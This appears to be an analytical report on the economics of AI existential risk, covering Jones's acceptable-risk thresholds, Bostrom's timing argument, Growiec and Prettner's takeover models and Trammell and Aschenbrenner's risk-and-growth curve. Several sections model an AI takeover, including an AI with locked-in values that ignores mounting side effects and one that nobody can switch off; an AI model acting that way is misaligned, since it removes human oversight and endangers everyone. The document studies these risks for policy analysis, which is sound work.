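When γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. In units of a year's current consumption, the whole future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with the infinite consumption of a singularity (own calculation from Jones's formula). People would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and up to 7.1% for a singularity. Even without AI, 2% growth doubles consumption every 35 years and brings utility most of the way from 6 to 7, so the main benefit of a singularity is getting there sooner.

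| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at exactly 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%.

The low cutoffs depend on the ceiling staying fixed. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise it. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics, so unlimited money now buys a better life than it did then. If AI brought new goods that raised the ceiling from 7 to 10, and ordinary growth never raised it, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 would be 35% instead of 7% (own calculation). But ordinary research also produces new goods, so only those that people wouldn't otherwise have, or would get much later, should count in AI's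 favor.

### AI that also helps people live longer

The last two columns of the table show a much stronger reason to take risks. If AI halves the ordinary death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". The utility from extra consumption is limited by a ceiling, while an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. In the formula, halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility a third more valuable. A planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for this gain, even if consumption never rose.

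One might object that part of this gain comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so with fewer deaths the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, and after a century it is 65% larger than it would otherwise be. His planner adds up everyone's utility, so she values a larger population as well as longer lives. Houlden shows the effect of population growth in the first model. If AI also raises population growth by n while it runs, the planner subtracts n from the hazard, and the rule becomes v(c*) = g/(m − n). Extra population growth of 1% would fully offset an extinction hazard of 1%, and she would never switch the AI off. Someone who cares about average rather than total wellbeing would reject this trade-off.

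Despite this objection, another version of Jones's model, which Houlden describes, also gives a figure of about 25%. In this version, the planner adds up the lifetime utility of each generation, and people discount their own later years. Houlden calculates that the planner accepts this risk if people discount at 1% a year and life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. A selfish person who discounts her own future at 1% a year and ignores everyone born later would accept the same risk.

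Without medical gains, lowering the discount rate lowers the cutoff. The cutoff goes to zero as the effective rate does, because the planner is then risking an endless future for a singularity worth only a finite amount. With medical gains, Jones finds that lowering the discount rate raises the cutoff. When he lowers the discount rate enough to make the effective rate 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 is 91%, compared with 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate.

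I wouldn't put much weight on the 91%, because it is sensitive to the discount rate. Jones chose a rate that makes the effective discount rate with AI almost zero, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much as the future without it. If the effective rates with and without AI were both 0.15 percentage points higher, the cutoff would be about 72% by my calculation. Jones also gives a simpler example with no discounting, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Even then, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

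Growiec and Prettner note that AI might also reduce the background hazard of extinction from pandemics or nuclear war, and they describe this case as equivalent to Jones's exercise. They add that AI could also raise that hazard, and that its own risk is probably orders of magnitude larger. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the benefits differ greatly in size. At ρ = 2%, removing a background hazard of 0.01% a year would justify a one-off risk of only 0.5% (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner don't answer Jones's argument, because their calculations leave out ordinary deaths, which occur at a hundred times that annual rate in his model.

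### What if only people now alive count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the medical argument much further. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On his view, everyone now alive will die from ageing and disease if superintelligence isn't built.

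In the simplest of his models, launching superintelligence raises people's life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. This threshold implies that a successful launch would make their remaining lives about 33 times longer, for instance 1,300 years instead of 40. In Jones's model, life expectancy only doubles, which explains most of the difference between his answer and Jones's.

Bostrom's other models add discounting, differences in the quality of life, progress in safety and a diminishing value of extra years. If people face a constant yearly chance of death and enjoy every year equally, discounting alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 69% at a rate of 1% a year, and to 44% at 3% (own calculation). Both figures are still high enough to support Bostrom's conclusion that people now alive should often accept a high chance of catastrophe.

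Even when the risk is below the threshold, it may be better to delay the launch if the risk is still falling. Suppose the current risk is 20% and 1% of people die each year. If the launch is delayed by a year, the 1% who die in that time lose an 80% chance of a very long life. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points (own calculation, without discounting).

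For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends moving fast until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have a finished system to study. He favours an earlier launch when he gives extra weight to the worst-off, presumably because people who are old or ill may die before a later one.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whether future people count. In a note at the start of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal point of view, with the aim of minimising existential risk, but left this for later work. He says a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include such factors.

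Some readers doubt that such a calculation can stay separate from policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that examining the parts separately helps. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

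Another exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was about whether societies should decide on this basis. A defender of the paper pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia, and not much to people in other countries. This is true of politics, but it doesn't show that governments are right to give those people so little weight.

Differences in whose lives count can also make safety research backfire. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder earlier tried to calculate an acceptable risk for humanity. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

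Suppose society would accept a 5% risk of extinction and a selfish developer would accept 30%. Neither would deploy an AI with a 40% risk. If researchers then publish a method that halves the risk to 20%, the developer deploys the AI and exposes everyone to a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

### Growiec and Prettner's thresholds

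Growiec and Prettner ask Jones's question about an AI takeover. They leave out medical gains and keep growth without a takeover at 1.75%. In one set of calculations, the takeover carries an immediate risk of extinction. In another, extinction is certain but comes only after T years, and they calculate the smallest T the planner would accept. The table shows their results for 30% growth and ρ = 3%.

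| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable immediate risk | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |

The March 2025 version uses γ = 2 as its baseline, and the April 2026 revision uses γ = 1.5. This change raises the acceptable immediate risk in the baseline more than 200-fold, although the results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 are the same in both versions. The acceptable risk for γ = 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, mainly because the paper's tables imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence, where utility is almost at its maximum.

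With γ = 1, the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity after 42 years of faster growth. By then, consumption would be about 300,000 times today's level. Because logarithmic utility keeps rising with consumption, she values those 42 years as much as an endless future of ordinary growth. At ρ = 3%, the years after year 42 also have only 28% of the total weight.

For γ above 1, the two rows of the table show the same result. Utility is close to its ceiling throughout, so extinction after T years removes a fraction e^(−ρT) of the value of the future. This fraction is 0.001% at T = 379 and 0.28% at T = 196, the same as the immediate risks in the row above (own calculation). The planner accepts certain extinction after 379 years only because they treat everything beyond that date as almost worthless.

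Changing the discount rate affects the two kinds of risk differently. The following figures are again for 30% growth, and Growiec also gives them in his February 2026 slides.

| ρ | Immediate risk, γ = 1 | Immediate risk, γ = 2 | Extinction date, γ = 1 | Extinction date, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.0002% | 267 years | 6,551 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.0007% | 85 years | 1,186 years |
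| 3% | 45% | 0.0012% | 42 years | 379 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.0013% | 30 years | 225 years |

If extinction is certain, a more patient planner wants it to come later, whatever her risk aversion, because she gives more weight to the years humanity would lose.

When the risk is immediate, patience affects the acceptable risk only by changing the value of faster growth. With logarithmic utility, welfare is log(c₀)/ρ + g/ρ². The second term, the value of growth, increases faster than the first as ρ falls, because the consumption gap between fast and slow growth widens over time and a patient planner gives more weight to distant years. As ρ approaches zero, the acceptable risk approaches 1 − 1.75/30, or 94% (own calculation).

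With γ = 2, a patient planner accepts less risk of immediate extinction than an impatient one, because ordinary growth also brings people to the ceiling on utility eventually and she doesn't mind waiting. With logarithmic utility, patience makes her more cautious about late extinction but much less cautious about immediate extinction. Whether caring about the long run favours caution therefore depends on the utility function.

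### A threshold that doesn't follow from the formula

Growiec and Prettner also combine the two kinds of risk in their revised baseline, with γ = 1.5. The planner faces an immediate risk of 0.003% and a further risk that an AI that isn't corrigible causes extinction after 50 years. She accepts the takeover if this later risk is below 1.2%. That limit is about four times the highest immediate risk she would accept, which makes sense because the years after year 50 have 22% of the total weight.

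The March 2025 version had a very different example. With γ = 2, 30% growth and ρ = 3%, it combined a 30% risk of immediate extinction with a 30% risk of later extinction if humanity survived the takeover. Growiec and Prettner wrote that the planner should accept these risks if the later extinction came at least 1,785 years after the takeover. Growiec repeated the claim in his February 2026 slides.

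It can't be right. Let W_A be welfare with a safe AI, W_B(T) welfare when extinction comes after T years, and W₀ welfare without a takeover. Expected welfare from the gamble is

0.7 × [0.7W_A + 0.3W_B(T)].

W_B(T) is always below W_A, so the gamble is worth less than 0.7W_A however late the second extinction comes. With γ = 2, faster growth adds almost nothing, so W₀ is about 99.999% of W_A and no date can make the gamble worthwhile. The same paper's limit of 0.001% on immediate risk already rules out a 30% risk.

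The error also occurs at γ = 1. With 5% growth, the same table gives a date of 2,533 years, although the planner would accept an immediate risk of only 8.7%. The table's dates are correct where a date should exist. With γ = 1 and 30% growth, for example, it gives 18 years, which matches the formula.

The likely cause is numerical. At ρ = 3%, the years after year 1,785 have a weight of about 5 × 10^(−24), so moving the date later no longer changes the computed result. The program probably stopped there and returned the date as a solution. The dates for γ = 2 also barely change when growth rises from 5% to 40%, which suggests that they depend more on the discount rate and the solver than on the economics.

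The April 2026 revision drops the claim and the table behind it, apparently without a correction notice. The slides predate the revision by two months, so readers may still find the figure there. The error made the cautious planner look far more tolerant of immediate risk than she is, but it doesn't affect the other thresholds for γ = 2.

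## Does faster growth raise or lower the total risk?

The thresholds above weigh a fixed risk against faster growth. But growth can change the risk, because new technologies can be dangerous and richer people can afford more protection.

Jones studied this trade-off in *Life and Growth* (2016) before he applied it to AI. Some technologies save lives, such as vaccines and safer highways, while others threaten them through pollution or nuclear accidents. Jones found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a richer society prefers safety to further growth. The best rate of consumption growth can then be far below what is feasible, and sometimes zero.

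In his AI model, doubling today's consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life more than fourfold if γ = 2. With logarithmic utility, it rises 2.2-fold, only slightly more than consumption does (own calculation).

*Life and Growth* also contains a "Russian roulette" model, in which developing new technology carries a risk of catastrophe. A planner with γ of at least 1 can avoid catastrophe by giving up growth as life becomes more valuable. This works only if a society that stops inventing is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a society that faces some risk every year even if it never invents anything again, such as one that already has nuclear weapons or can engineer pathogens.

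State risk depends on the technology a society has, while transition risk comes from developing new technology. The two have very different implications for growth.

### Why risk can rise and then fall

In their main model, A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. It actually consumes a share x and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous but profitable methods. Consumption is C = Ax, and the extinction hazard is

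m = m̄A^α x^β,

where m̄ is a constant. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, while consuming 10% less cuts it by 19%.

The idea goes back to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, in which society also chooses what kind of technology to develop. In Trammell's 2021 version, technology grows at a given rate, as it does in the joint model. Growiec and Prettner quote the joint formula with consumption C in place of technology A. This makes safety look easier, because giving up consumption then reduces the hazard through both x and C.

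The planner gives up consumption until the last 1% costs her as much utility as the resulting fall in the hazard is worth. If V is the expected welfare of everyone from now on, this means u′(C)C = βmV, or

m = u′(C)C/(βV).

In a poor society, an extra 1% of consumption adds a lot of utility and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As society gets richer, V rises and, if γ is above 1, u′(C)C falls. At some point the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard falls from then on. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed the same shape for income inequality.

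Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with γ = 1.5, ρ = 2% and technology growth of 2% a year. They start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. The hazard peaks around 2049, at roughly 0.18% a year by their formula, and humanity's chance of surviving forever from today is 65%. In the long run, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year and the consumed share of output falls by 1.2% a year, so almost all output eventually goes to safety. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than the consumed share shrinks (own calculation from their formulas).

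The 65% is an illustration, since they chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see. They also admit that it is odd for the planner to spend nothing on safety while the hazard rises. If the first dollars spent on safety were extremely effective, she would start earlier, but the long-run results would stay the same.

Whether humanity can survive forever depends on risk aversion.

| Risk aversion γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
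|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | settles at a constant level above zero | none |
| 1 | falls in proportion to 1/t | none |
| Above 1 | falls by a constant percentage a year | positive |

With γ below 1, utility has no upper limit, and the planner's gain from another 1% of consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, so she never has a reason to push the hazard towards zero. At γ = 1 she does push it towards zero, but so slowly that the hazards of all future years still add up to infinity. With γ above 1, her gain from consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard falls fast enough for the total to stay finite.

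### How faster growth can reduce the total

Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and society has to pass through a dangerous range of levels before it reaches safe ones. If the hazard in that range is 0.5% a year and the passage takes 100 years, society has a 61% chance of surviving it. If technology grows twice as fast, the passage takes 50 years and the chance rises to 78% (own calculation).

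In general, total risk is the sum over all technology levels of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time society spends there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write this as

∫ m(t) dt = ∫ m(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the amount of new technology per year. A higher Ȧ makes the right-hand side smaller if it is finite. If it is infinite, extinction is certain anyway, and a temporary burst of growth can't make it more likely. The hazard in a given year may well go up during the burst, because society reaches the dangerous levels sooner, so people living through it could easily conclude that growth was making extinction more likely overall.

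Stagnation is the worst case because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, humanity would presumably not survive.

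Growth that steadily slows can still lead to extinction. In their simulation, if technology grows as a power of time, that power must exceed five for humanity to have any chance of lasting survival (own calculation, correcting a sign in their printed condition).

Safety policy strengthens the case for growth. If people expect to be much richer soon, they value the future more, so they spend more now to protect it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth would add about 0.7 percentage points to the 65% chance of lasting survival. The effect is small because the jump removes only ten years of risk. If the growth rate instead doubled permanently, the chance would be at least 81%, and with growth of 30% a year it would be at least 97% (own calculation).

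The last figure assumes that faster growth takes society along the same path of technologies, and that whoever is in charge keeps choosing the best safety policy. An AI takeover could violate both assumptions, so the figure may not be a strong argument for the growth explosion that a takeover might bring.

### When the argument fails

**Weak safety technology.** If society keeps consumption constant and spends all the gains from new technology on safety, the hazard falls only when β is greater than α. Otherwise each advance creates more danger than its whole output can remove, and people can't survive in the long run unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count zero consumption as the destruction of civilisation too, so growth makes no difference to whether civilisation is destroyed.

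When risk aversion is low (γ below 1), extinction is certain in the model, but faster growth can bring it sooner. A society that stagnated at a primitive level might last a very long time, whereas a fast-growing one soon reaches the constant hazard that its planner will tolerate.

Faster growth can also raise total risk if safety improves with time rather than with wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace while the danger grows with technology. In their example, speeding up technology reduces the chance of lasting survival from a positive value to zero.

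This result covers only an acceleration that brings forward everything that affects the hazard. If society can choose which research to speed up, accelerating vaccine development while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may work better than changing the speed of all research. AI research is only one sector, so faster progress there won't necessarily make nuclear weapons or biotechnology safer at the same rate.

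The planner in the model acts for everyone, but real governments and companies compete and coordinate poorly. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argued that states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Greater wealth also gives every rival more to spend on weapons.

Currie's (2026) student thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, is slightly more hopeful. If racing raises consumption, the competitors in his model eventually become rich enough to stop, though often not when it would be best for everyone. Welfare is higher when they trust each other more and when the leader has a larger advantage. With a big enough lead, a team may be able to take all the precautions a planner would want and still win.

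The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version of the model, which made risks depend on consumption. As *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains, he thought technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. In that model, a society could become safer by consuming less, without dealing with the technology behind the risks. The 2024 model partly addresses this objection by making the hazard rise with technology, but it still assumes that society can reduce any hazard by giving up enough consumption. That might not be true of a pathogen whose recipe is public or an AI that nobody can switch off.

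### Risk from discovery itself

If the danger comes from making discoveries, growing faster means taking the same risks sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for this case is

m = m̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β,

where ζ measures how the hazard responds to the pace of development. Doubling the pace halves the time spent on each advance but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so with the safety policy held fixed, total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1) (own calculation). At ζ = 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette, the speed makes no difference. At ζ = 2, doubling the pace doubles the risk, for instance because researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

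Stopping growth altogether reduces transition risk, because society never runs the later experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that a good safety policy considerably widens the range of cases in which faster growth reduces this risk. This is reassuring only if governments or companies adopt such a policy.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk and find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk, so society faces no trade-off between them. According to a passage from the newer version that appears in 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026), the rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

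The safest growth rate depends heavily on how large the transition hazard is at a given rate of growth, as a simple example shows. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a year at any growth rate, and the transition hazard rises with the square of growth. Total risk per unit of progress is then lowest when the two hazards are equal. If the transition hazard is 0.1% at 2% growth, 2% is the safest rate, and total risk for the same progress would be 7.5 times as high at 30% growth. If the transition hazard reaches 0.1% only at 30% growth, 30% is the safest rate (own calculation). Nobody has measured how the hazard responds to growth this fast.

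*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same split to AI development. State risk depends on how many months developers spend at each level of AI capability, and step risk depends on how far capability rises. In the reference scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, and state risk accounts for half of the cumulative hazard. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, the probability would rise to 88% (own calculation).

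Safety research can reverse this result. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from the same 75% and assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. A one-year pause just before the dangerous period would lower the probability to about 39%, ignoring any risk during the pause (own calculation). The step hazard stops during a pause, while the state hazard continues at the frozen capability and falls as researchers learn. The benefit depends heavily on the assumed speed of learning, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* derives its speed from a judgement about risk rather than from data.

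The disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner is therefore partly about where safety comes from. Slower growth delays safety if it comes mainly from wealth and better technology, but gives people time to develop it before they need it if it comes mainly from years of research. Safety probably comes from both to some extent, as stronger AI models may also make safety research more productive.

### An AI that ignores the side effects

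The Kuznets curve requires someone to notice the danger and pay to reduce it. Nobody does this in Growiec and Prettner's failure mode of mounting side effects, because the AI in charge has locked-in values.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, such an AI would keep x at 1 forever. Starting from a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival would fall to 37% after 152 years if the economy grew by 2% a year, or after 19 years if it grew by 30% a year (own calculation). With the best safety policy, 30% growth gave at least a 97% chance of surviving forever. The effect of a growth explosion on risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether safety policy continues after the takeover.

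Growiec and Prettner use a milder formula, in which the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption:

m = ε log C.

With steady growth, this hazard rises by the same amount each year, and ε sets how strongly it responds to consumption. If consumption starts at subsistence (C = 1) and grows at rate g, the expected time until extinction is

√(π/(2εg)).

A larger ε or faster growth shortens it. Extinction is certain in the end, so growth affects only when it comes.

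For each growth rate and discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find the ε at which the planner is indifferent between this AI and no AI. At 30% growth, ρ = 3% and nearly logarithmic utility, this threshold is 0.00087. The simple formula would then give an expected survival time of 78 years. Their longer formula gives 52 years (own calculation) if consumption starts at 47,000 times subsistence, as in their other calculations.

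The hazard is already 0.93% a year on the first day, because log 47,000 is about 10.8, and it takes 36 years of 30% growth to double. Most of the early danger in this mounting risk therefore comes from the level of wealth at the takeover, not from the faster growth that follows.

A more patient planner accepts only a smaller ε. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the highest ε she accepts falls to 0.000064, which implies about 250 years of expected survival. At 5%, it rises to 0.00116, or 42 years (own calculation for both survival times). She also accepts a higher ε when growth is faster, because incomes rise more quickly before extinction. At a discount rate of 3%, the threshold rises from 0.00042 with 10% growth to 0.00099 with 40% growth.

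### Would a cautious planner never accept such an AI?

In the March 2025 version, Growiec and Prettner concluded that the planner should never develop an AI with this kind of mounting risk if γ = 2. Their table's cells for γ = 2 were blank because the program had found no solution.

A solution must exist because the planner prefers a completely safe AI (ε = 0), which makes people richer, to no AI. Welfare changes smoothly as ε rises from zero, so she must also accept some small positive ε. At 30% growth, with ρ = 3% and γ = 2, the largest ε she accepts is about 0.00000002.

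The April 2026 revision replaces the blanks with "~0" and explains that AI is acceptable only if ε is so close to zero that it is below numerical precision. This is more accurate, but the discussion still uses "never" for the new baseline of γ = 1.5. The correct limit on ε there is about 0.000004, which ordinary software can easily represent, and the revision's next table contains much smaller numbers.

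Some of the missing values are not small. For example, with nearly logarithmic utility, 5% growth and ρ = 3%, the revision also gives "~0", but the limit is about 0.0002 (own calculation). That is larger than the 0.00012 the revision reports for the same growth at ρ = 1%, so the search must have missed the solution.

The revision adds a second formula, in which the hazard rises with consumption but can't exceed a ceiling. The table compares both formulas at 30% growth and ρ = 3%. The first ε and the ceilings are from Growiec and Prettner, and the other figures are this report's calculations.

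| γ | Highest acceptable ε | Hazard at takeover | Expected survival | Highest acceptable ceiling on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00087 | 0.93% a year | 52 years | 1.65% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.000004 | 0.004% a year | 1,100 years | 0.0088% a year |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 0.00002% a year | 18,000 years | 0.000036% a year |

The ceilings add little information beyond the acceptable immediate risk. With the values Growiec and Prettner choose, the hazard is about 90% of its ceiling at the takeover and reaches 99% within three years, so it is practically constant. For γ = 1.5, a constant hazard of 0.0088% a year does as much damage at ρ = 3% as a one-off risk of 0.29%, which is almost exactly the 0.28% immediate risk the planner would accept.

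## How is willingness to pay to avoid extinction calculated?

Willingness to pay is the most consumption a person would give up for a given reduction in risk. The thresholds above determine whether a planner should accept an AI takeover. The willingness-to-pay calculation assumes the takeover will happen and measures how much consumption people would give up to make it safe.

Economists calculate willingness to pay to avoid extinction either from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death or by comparing whole futures in a growth model. The two methods give the same answer when the risk is small but different answers when it is large.

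### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay to remove a small risk, not on what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how researchers estimate the official figures for the value of a statistical life. They can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or measure how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, such as servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to ask people. For 2021, the US Department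 of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency used about $12.2 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). This comparison exaggerates the burden, because the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, while GDP is a yearly figure. If the risk is twenty years away, people can spread the payment out at $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP per head, or 12% if it is ten years away. Jones gives round figures of 5% and 10% for these cases.

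The $10 million is about 180 times average yearly consumption in the United States ($56,000 in 2023). This fits Jones's earlier estimate that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If an average American has 40 years left and discounts them at 1.5% a year, those years count as 30 full years, and 30 times 6 is 180 (own calculation).

Jones compares his calculation with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3% by cutting back economic activity, which lowered GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3% risk would be worth $30,000 a person, or 35% of a year's GDP per head, far more than the 4% lost. Jones also cites a 2020 estimate he made with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow that society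 would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

He warns that the analogy has many limits, and that there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount. Using it as a price is also a problem because the 0.3% is roughly the share of Americans who died despite the precautions, whereas a price would have to compare the cost with the deaths that the precautions prevented. Some of the output was also probably lost to disruption that nobody chose. The pandemic is better used as evidence that a rich society will put up with losses of this size when it can see the threat.

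### Why a price for small risks doesn't scale up

If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, simple multiplication gives $1 million for removing a 10% risk of death and $10 million for escaping certain death. Few people have $10 million. The value of a statistical life measures what people pay per unit of risk reduction when the payment barely changes how they live. As the payment grows, a person gives up restaurant meals first and her home later, so each further dollar reduces her utility more than the last.

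To see how quickly this matters, measure consumption in multiples of this year's amount and let the rest of a person's life be worth 180. She will pay a share x of this year's consumption to remove an immediate risk p as long as the utility she loses by paying is no greater than the expected loss from the risk:

u(1) − u(1 − x) = 180p.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), x is 1 − e^(−180p). With γ = 2, it is 180p/(1 + 180p). The table gives the results as a share of one year's consumption (own calculation).

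| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| 1% | 180% | 83% | 64% |
| 10% | 1,800% | almost 100% | 95% |

The wage studies deal with risks like those in the top row, where multiplication works. Jones's 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and multiplication then gives 180% of a year's consumption, which is more than anyone can pay out of that year's consumption.

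She can pay much more in total if she spreads the cost over her life. On the same assumptions, removing a 1% risk is worth a little under 6% of her consumption every year, whether γ is 1 or 2, which is close to the 6% that multiplication gives. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 60%, but the correct figure is 45% with γ = 1 and 37.5% with γ = 2. An individual can spread the cost by borrowing. Humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from, but it can invest less or start paying well before the danger arrives.

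In Jones's full model of what society should spend on AI safety, the same shortcut gives 40% of GDP, but the exact solution is 15.8%.

Multiplying the risk by the value of life understates how much people would have to be paid to accept a risk. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, extra consumption can raise a person's utility only from 6 to at most 7, so no amount of money would persuade her to take an immediate risk above one in seven. Yet she would pay only 46% of her yearly consumption to remove a one-in-seven risk (own calculation).

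### Catastrophe policy for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to a case close to its usual use. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, which they call global catastrophes. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

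Their proposed package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything now and gets the benefit only in ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance uses, reduces the value to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans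 who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion even if the calculation excludes everyone born later.

The cut in each person's risk is about 1 in 1,800, only five or six times the size of the risks used to derive the official values. The cost is about $1,200 per American over the decade, which people could pay without changing how they live. Jones's $100,000 is for a risk much further in size from those behind the official values, and paying it would change how people live.

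The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, resemble ours. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, the Transportation Department's central value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8 trillion, twenty times the cost.

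Health economists often value a year of life in good health rather than a whole life, and this method brings the benefit much closer to the cost. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version of the calculation puts the benefit at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the $50,000 that American analysts often cite, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe many parts of it would still pass.

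The proposed spending includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a very small share of the total. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. On the proposal's cautious assumptions, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 (own calculation).

Future generations are deliberately left out of the calculation. Many longtermists, who are particularly concerned with the long-run future, think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on this premise would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might, for instance, cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would vote it out of office.

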